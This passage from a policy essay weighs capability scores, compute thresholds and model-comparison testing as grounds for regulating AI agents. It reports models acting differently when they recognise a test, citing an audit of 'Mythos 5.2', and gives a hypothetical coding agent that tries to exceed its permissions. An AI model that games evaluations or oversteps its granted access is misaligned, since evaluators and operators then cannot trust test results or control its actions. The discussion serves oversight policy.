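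The usual reply is that capability scores go out of date too quickly to put in a law. In November 2025, for example, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend too. Suppose lawmakers had set a threshold at two-hour tasks when the best models could complete 16-minute ones. Models would have needed about three doublings to reach it, which would take about 24 months at the slower rate and 14 at the faster one.

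The tests also become too easy as models improve. Some recent models succeed at nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, and without the cap on tokens, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a maximum task length. If a law specified this test, regulators would soon be unable to use it to distinguish between the most capable models.

Capability scores are also harder to verify than tool lists. The same model may get a different score in another scaffold or with a bigger budget, and the newer version of Mythos Preview beat the earlier one without a new release. Published scores can also be wrong. Bulut found 41 SWE-bench runs whose reported total could be checked against the task-by-task results, and two did not match. One of these had a reported score of 52.8%, but its file marked 89.8% of the tasks as unsolved.

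A model that completes a simulated attack evidently has the ability to do so, which means a capability score gives at least a minimum. Tests of conduct have the further weakness that a model may behave well in a test and badly elsewhere, especially if it recognised the test. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that test awareness influenced the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour.

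The EU AI Act's compute threshold avoids some of these difficulties, because a developer can count training operations once and the number never changes. But the threshold poorly predicts how a particular agent will behave, and it leaves out the agent's scaffold and budget.

These are good reasons to keep capability out of the definition, where a disputed score would leave an operator unsure whether the law applied. They are weaker reasons to ignore capability when setting duties, because the operator still has to limit and log the agent's actions even if a score is wrong or out of date.

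The law could also require a comparison instead of a fixed score. Whenever an operator changed the model in an agent with open-ended tools, the operator would run the old and new models through the same current scenarios, in its own scaffold and with its own budget. Suppose an employer's old coding model tries to go beyond its permissions in 1 of 100 scenarios, and the new one does so in 8. The employer would then have to keep approvals switched on, or remove some of the agent's access, until it had dealt with the cause. The scenarios would need to be replaced regularly, but this wouldn't require amending the legal rule.

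Small operators could not do this alone, though it might take less work than it seems. Bulut found that 25 well-chosen tasks were enough to estimate an agent's score on all 500 to within about 3 percentage points. When a model and a scaffold had each appeared in other runs, but never together, Bulut could predict the combination's score with an average error of about 7 points. Suppliers could therefore test each model in a few standard scaffolds and publish the results. Operators would then need to check only what was unusual about their own set-up.

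However, these figures measure success at programming, and harmful conduct may be much less predictable. Mythos 5.1's behaviour changed greatly between AISI's replay and its new scenarios. An operator with access to sensitive systems would therefore still need to test its own agent, including in runs that start after something has already gone wrong.
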